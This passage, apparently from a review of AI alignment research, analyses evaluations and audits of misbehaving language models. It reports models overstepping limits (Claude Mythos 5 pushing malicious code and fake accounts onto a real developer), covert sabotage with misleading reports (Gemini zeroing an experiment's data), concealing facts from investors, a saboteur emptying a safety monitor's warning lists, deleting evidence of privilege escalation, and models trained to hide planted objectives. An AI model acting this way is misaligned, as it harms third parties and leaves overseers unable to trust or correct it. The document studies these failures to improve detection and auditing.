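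Whether misbehaving could achieve anything had little effect on how often the models misbehaved. An agent that hides a message to avoid being replaced should do so less often when hiding it cannot work, much as rats pressed a lever less after they came to dislike the food it produced. The researchers take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. But they don't know whether the models noticed the difference, which was often subtler than the threats and conflicts.

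The regression also gives each factor the same effect regardless of the others, so it can't show whether an agent responds to a threat mainly when misbehaving could avert it, as one would expect of a strategic agent.

Järviniemi and colleagues did not develop explicit models of what the language models believed or were trying to achieve, and they say their work provides no direct evidence on those questions. In its summary, UK AISI goes further and says the results support the view that earlier, isolated cases of misbehaviour partly indicate genuine misalignment. That seems too strong, because UK AISI also accepts that a goal conflict might simply make the opportunity to misbehave more noticeable.

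### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that an error in the instructions prohibited the intended route. After failing to get the data within the rules, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project on GitHub, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

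The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI did not yet know to what extent the model had believed this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which such a mistake is easier to understand, because evaluators had wrongly told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

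UK AISI investigated by replaying the attack with changed information. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In separate replays, the researchers asked the model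 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

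Supplying the missing information did not stop the model, so its absence cannot fully explain the attack. But this does not prove that the model knew it was harming someone while it acted. Asking a model a question may make it consider something it otherwise would not have, and across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm. When the researchers repeated the question after every turn, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, though it had received no good evidence for this. The answer it gave before resuming the attack may therefore differ from what it would have said halfway through.

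The model violated the prohibition in three runs, which is worrying, but it complied in the other 22. A direct prohibition changed its behaviour far more than facts about the victim did, so instructions did influence the model.

Anthropic's replays suggest that timing also matters. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. In replays from the middle or late stages, the model stopped on its own 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when edits showed that it was dealing with real developers. The early edit cut the odds of attacking by a factor of about 33, and the later edits by about 2.6. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" keeps the attack going.

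The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the early edit changed the model's own reasoning while the later ones supplied facts about its targets. Making the same edit at every stage would separate the effect of timing from that of the kind of edit. Still, the early result is evidence against a fixed aim of harming people or complete indifference to harm, since either should have persisted after a reminder that people might get hurt. A simple misunderstanding is hard to reconcile with the later results. Both sets of results are consistent with a strong tendency to finish the task by whatever route the model has already chosen.

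### Mistakes that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers have such a file. Some arguments were circular. For example, the model reasoned that the exercise must be solvable and attacking the maintainer was the only route left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

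All the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it complete the task. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, because Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models.

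The pattern is suggestive, but the maintainer really was human. Sound arguments would mostly reach that conclusion, so bad ones would tend to reach the opposite one even without any bias. A stronger test would make the true answer the convenient one. If the model could proceed only by concluding that a person was real, a model with motivated reasoning should give invalid arguments for that conclusion.

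The researchers then looked for the same behaviour in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, probably for different reasons. In the models' reasoning, GPT-5.5's grounds for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the obstacles disappeared.

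### Did the model know?

To separate ordinary mistakes from knowing violations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, examine what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how it behaved in similar runs.

Their clearest example is a simulated AI laboratory in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove some of a model's internal representations during training. The project lead overruled the objection and restricted Gemini's posting permissions. Gemini noted that cancelling the run would alert the team, and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It replaced the data specifying what to remove with zeros, so the run seemed to succeed but removed nothing. Gemini left this out of its report to the team and disclosed it only when the project lead asked about it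 directly.

An accidental replacement could have produced the same file of zeros, but it would not explain the plan to act subtly. The misleading report is further evidence that the replacement was deliberate. Gemini's later statement that it had hidden its actions is weaker evidence, because models' explanations of their own behaviour can be wrong, as Claude's account of its addition was.

Gemini intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one of 20 runs. Many of the others interfered but told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had adjusted the scenario while testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The scenario also supplied Gemini's history of objections, in old messages that the model read. Gemini may have been continuing the character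 in those messages rather than acting on a preference it would show elsewhere. Removing that history would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The second case is less clear. GPT-5.5 was working for Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company, and sent investors a notice of how much money they would share. It later read a file showing a $35,000 payment to Marcus and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice without her approval. When an investor questioned the figure, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that did not mention the payment, and it removed the payment from the file when Marcus asked. But it refused to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment.

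The first notice could have been an ordinary mistake, but the later steps are harder to excuse because the model had seen the relevant documents. In a similar run, GPT-5.5 recognised that the notice would mislead investors and refused to send it. The model can therefore recognise the problem, but it may not have done so in the run where it helped. Marcus had described the payment as an outdated planning exercise, and GPT-5.5 may have accepted this.

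### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes all these experiments harder to interpret. A model may respond to signs of a test instead of the situation the test is meant to represent, just as the horse Clever Hans responded to his questioner's cues instead of the sum.

A model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, in which case the test underestimates the risk. The test can also overestimate the risk, because a model may see no harm in attacking victims it thinks are simulated.

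Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the runs where it does not suspect a test and in none of the runs where it does. If a new version suspects a test in 80% of runs instead of 2%, its measured rate of misbehaviour will fall from 39% to 8%, although its behaviour outside tests has not improved.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested makes the AISI study's results harder to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated challenges. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Mythos 5.1, for example, tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues say that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra presents a different problem, since in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that the results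 of its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently with real results, though its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

Counting written suspicions may miss many cases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found signs of suspicion in about 29% of Mythos Preview's test transcripts in which the model had written nothing about it. A model may also say it is in a simulation when it isn't. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for such reasoning in the company's internal use of its models. They therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. This makes sense for finding dangerous behaviour, but it leaves open how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

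The factors that researchers vary can also affect models' awareness of being tested. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues found that goal conflicts raised the odds of Claude 4.5 models saying that they were being tested by up to a factor of two. The measured effect of goal conflict on misbehaviour is therefore too small if awareness makes models behave better, and too large if it makes them play the part of a rebellious AI.

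One partial check is to compare runs where a model wrote that it suspected a test with runs where the same model did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs where it wrote this and four of the eight where it did not. That difference is far too small to be meaningful in 20 runs, and the model may have suspected a test in some of those eight runs without writing it down.

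### Reading beliefs from activations

In all these cases, the evidence about a model's beliefs came mostly from what it wrote. A probe can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the grid-world study mentioned earlier, tried probing on a much simpler task, where a language model had to reach a marked square on a grid with obstacles.

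The researchers first compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse on harder grids, but changing a grid without changing its difficulty had little effect. The map that their probes decoded from the model's activations was rough but contained the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

Suppose the goal is three squares directly above the agent, with nothing in the way, and the agent moves right. The move could be a mistake or a sign of a different goal. If the map decoded from the agent's activations puts the goal to the right, the move is sensible given that belief. If the map has the goal in the correct place, the move needs another explanation, such as poor planning.

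The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded maps. This suggests that some apparently wrong moves came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a different aim, which behaviour alone could not have shown.

However, general consistency is not enough to establish the point. On an open grid, if the goal is in a different row and column from the agent, two of the four possible moves bring it closer, so a random move would agree with any such map half the time. The informative cases are those where the best moves on the real map differ from the best moves on the decoded map. If the agent then follows the decoded map, its error probably reflects its belief, but if it follows the real map, the probe was probably wrong.

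Even this comparison could mislead. If the activations already contain the decision to move right, a flexible probe might use that decision to predict that the goal is on the right. The map would then agree with the move because it was partly derived from the move. This concern is realistic because the study found that after the model had reasoned about the task, its activations contained relatively more information about the immediate move and less about the overall layout. Changing the encoded position of the goal and checking whether the agent changes direction would be a stronger test, as it was for the cheese channels in the maze agent.

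### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither inferring goals from behaviour nor looking for them in a model's internal states can measure them objectively. It examines the assumptions behind both approaches and finds technical and conceptual problems with each. It suggests treating goal-directedness instead as something that emerges in systems of interacting agents.

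Several results support part of this argument. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any goal can fit any behaviour applies here. The finding that strategic factors explain about half of models' unsanctioned behaviour depends on which factors the researchers picked. Looking inside a model also requires assumptions. The grid-world researchers had to assume that the agent was trying to reach the marked square before they could call a move sensible given the decoded map.

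Some claims about goals are less subjective than others because they can be tested. Suppose one observer thinks that Mythos 5 attacked the GitHub project to get the protected data, and another thinks that once it had begun the attack, it would carry on regardless. In a replay, researchers could give the model the data halfway through the attack. The first explanation predicts that the model would stop, and the second that it would continue. Both observers would count the same number of continued attacks, whether or not they agreed to call the cause a goal.

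The argument is therefore strongest against a single score for how goal-directed a system is, or a claim to have found its one true goal. It is weaker against comparisons between specific explanations that predict different behaviour. The observer still has to make choices, including which explanations to compare and which situations to test. For example, an observer who had not thought of momentum as an explanation would have had no reason to hand over the data halfway through the attack.

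## Audits of models with a planted objective

In an auditing game, some researchers train a language model to pursue a particular objective, and others, who don't know the objective, try to find it. The organisers know the right answer, so they can score behavioural and internal methods on the same model. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, researchers had no known answer to check their explanations against.

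### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models have flaws, and if one gives higher scores to answers that recommend a film, the language model may learn to recommend films to people who asked about something else.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Their paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describes a game in which four teams tried to find this objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The successful teams' methods included prompting the model to give revealing answers, searching the training data and examining the model's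 activations.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They trained it in three stages:

1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes.
2. The researchers trained it to prefer answers that exploited many of these biases over answers that exploited few. They left five biases out of this stage.
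3. They trained it to keep its objective secret under questioning.

### From odd details to an objective

The model adds things to its answers that few users would want, such as extra decimal places, the populations of countries in brackets, film recommendations and calls to vote. In one sample conversation, it denies having a hidden agenda and says in the same reply that July has "31.0 days".

One decimal could be a formatting slip. If the model keeps adding decimals to whole numbers whatever the subject, it is probably following a rule, and the auditor can ask what would have taught it that rule. The decimals don't make the answers more useful, and they have nothing in common with the model's habits involving films or voting. An aim of pleasing a flawed grader would explain all of these habits without a separate cause for each.

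The five omitted biases test whether the model had learned more than the rewarded habits. If it had learned only those habits, it would have no reason to exploit the omitted biases more often, but if it aimed for high scores, it would exploit any bias it knew about. After the second stage, it exploited both the rewarded and the omitted biases more. This is good evidence of a general tendency, though the model might also have learned to act like the assistants in the documents. An auditor without the documents could try a similar test by telling the model about an invented bias and checking whether its answers change.

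After the third stage, the replica almost never admitted its objective when asked, even when the questioner already knew it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also had it write the user's next message and complete a third-person passage about the assistant. These methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively, but they failed on the replica.

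The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many simpler features. One feature was active when the model added a needless decimal, recommended a film or urged people to vote, and also when it read the documents about reward models. This suggests that the oddities have a common mechanism, which an auditor who saw only the answers would have to infer. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers already knew the objective when they picked it from the 20 most active features. They did not run a new auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

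### The advantage of seeing the training data

The original game doesn't show whether internal methods beat behavioural ones. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the fourth had neither, so either kind of access could explain the difference in results. With only four teams, differences in skill could also explain it. The internal evidence also drew on the training data, because the study's sparse autoencoder had been trained on the synthetic documents.

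Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the game without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

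Searching the data is unusually helpful in this game because the documents explicitly describe the biases. An objective that arises by accident is unlikely to come with a written description. In CoinRun, for instance, the coin was at the far right of every training level. An auditor would have to notice that no level placed it elsewhere, which is harder than finding a suspicious document.

### A benchmark of 56 models

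Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger set of models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour once with example conversations and once with documents describing it. They then made two versions of each model, using a weaker and a stronger method to train it not to confess, for 56 models in all.

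The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. The researchers tested 13 set-ups, running each one 16 times per model.

Three of the behavioural tools change how the agent prompts the target. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer, user sampling has the target write the user's message, and text completion has it continue a passage outside the chat format. The agent could use these tools itself or have a helper model write many varied prompts. The agent could also read results from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through simulated conversations.

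The internal tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and honesty steering. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Honesty steering changes the target's activations while it writes by adding a pattern associated with honest answers.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
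| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The benefit of internal tools depended on how the target model was trained. For models that learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the success rate averaged 46.9% with an internal tool and 40.2% with chat alone. For those that learned from conversations, it was about 34% either way. With the stronger training against confession, internal tools lowered success by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. Models that combined this stronger training with example conversations were the hardest to audit, and no tool of either kind raised success on them by more than 2.1 points.

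The behavioural tools owed their whole advantage to the helper, since the same techniques did no better than chat without one. The agent could tell the helper what to look for, whereas the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle worked from 50 generic prompts. An internal tool with equally targeted prompts might have done better. Text completion was also best on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. It may have worked partly by making the model reproduce its training material, which would again be an advantage of seeing the data.

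The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the scoring didn't penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right.

### Why good evidence may not help an auditor

A tool may produce evidence that points to the right answer without making the auditor more successful. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

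First, agents don't use their tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also send an agent in the wrong direction. Under honesty steering, models often claimed faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours.

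Finally, the agent has to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder gave agents a relevant clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Agents can also misinterpret behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for an attempt to please the user.

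One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. The useful clue came from user sampling, in which the model writes users' messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared the model's replies to staff of different AI companies. It found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

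The other model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 when prefilling with a helper. In both cases, the agent used the tool's output to decide which question to ask, then confirmed the answer through ordinary conversation.

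### When a model explains itself

A tool that inspects a model's internals may appear useful only because nobody tried asking the model properly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this by controlling how truthfully models explained themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A model might decide whether to buy a car based on its year and horsepower. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to cite an unrelated one, such as a rule about brand and colour, and some were not trained to explain themselves.

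An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows its average accuracy. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No training in explanation | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (internal) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
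| Sparse autoencoder (internal) | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked better than any internal tool. When they were false, they did slightly more harm than good, and the best internal tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the decision. Most of the other internal tools added little because, like probes, they mainly detected which facts the model had represented, whether or not it used them.

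A simple program was built to use the fact that the rules were decision trees. It picked trees that fitted the ten decisions and was right 78.5% of the time on the models with false explanations. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped about as much as the best internal tool, but auditors of a real model don't have that knowledge.

A model's reasoning can also reveal a planted behaviour it was not trained to explain. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave 163 models one of three medical biases, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained only the final answers, not the written reasoning. An auditing agent started with ten biased answers and could then question the model. It did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty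 steering made the age bias harder to find.

### Are planted objectives realistic?

An objective may be easy to find because of how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

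Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on it. The researchers then trained new models on the first models' answers. The new models displayed the quirk about as often, but the oracles identified it only 16.3% of the time. One possible reason is that the original training texts had an unnatural style that left its own trace in the activations, and the new models never saw those texts. Quirks were also often hard to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how an unplanned behaviour would arise.

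The oracles could also compare each model's activations with those of the same model before it acquired the quirk. Real auditors often lack this advantage because many commercial models have no obvious earlier version that is known to be free of the problem.

In other ways, planted objectives may be harder to find than natural ones. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental objective might not have had such training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes testing auditing methods on censored models instead, since researchers did not plant what those models conceal. Such models would be more realistic in this respect, but censorship of particular subjects is quite different from a hidden goal.

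### Audits before release

Anthropic's audits of new models use both kinds of evidence. For the behavioural part, Petri runs simulated conversations and a human auditor reviews the results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor correctly classified all five in two hours. Random guessing would do that once in 32 attempts on average.

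Petri's own reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations usually noted the sabotage, but these cases got lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder faults. Two of the saboteurs had average scores no worse than those of the harmless models. The auditor found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

In one conversation, the user asked a saboteur model to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed. A careless programmer might have done the same to save memory, so this error alone doesn't distinguish sabotage from incompetence. Another saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, which is much harder to explain as a mistake.

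The result is encouraging for behavioural audits, but the researchers had not trained these models to hide their sabotage. A model that recognised the test might also behave well until the audit was over. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Petri's conversations were easy to tell from real ones. Giving Petri real code and instructions raised its realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%.

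Supporters of internal methods argue that they are needed when a model's words and behavior can't be trusted. In its 2026 audits, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the tool revealed cases in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A summary titled *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that in a separate auditing game, agents without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and under 3% of the time without it.

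*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two further cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the tool's output showed signs that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system, then deleted files to remove the evidence. The tool's output described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection, though deleting files could also be ordinary tidying up.

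Such descriptions need checking because they often contain invented details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, not that each of its claims is true. The tool might also describe a deletion as concealment because the surrounding text makes it look suspicious. Anthropic's findings on Opus 4.6 are more convincing than the descriptions alone because Anthropic checked them with independent methods.

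Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the tool could explain a wrong answer. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, the square might have misled it, or it might have got the question wrong anyway. To find out which, they removed the square and asked again. A judge then tried to tell which explanation was right from the tool's description of the model's activations. The judge's accuracy improved early in the tool's training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. An auditor who can rerun the model can instead change the circumstances and see what it does.
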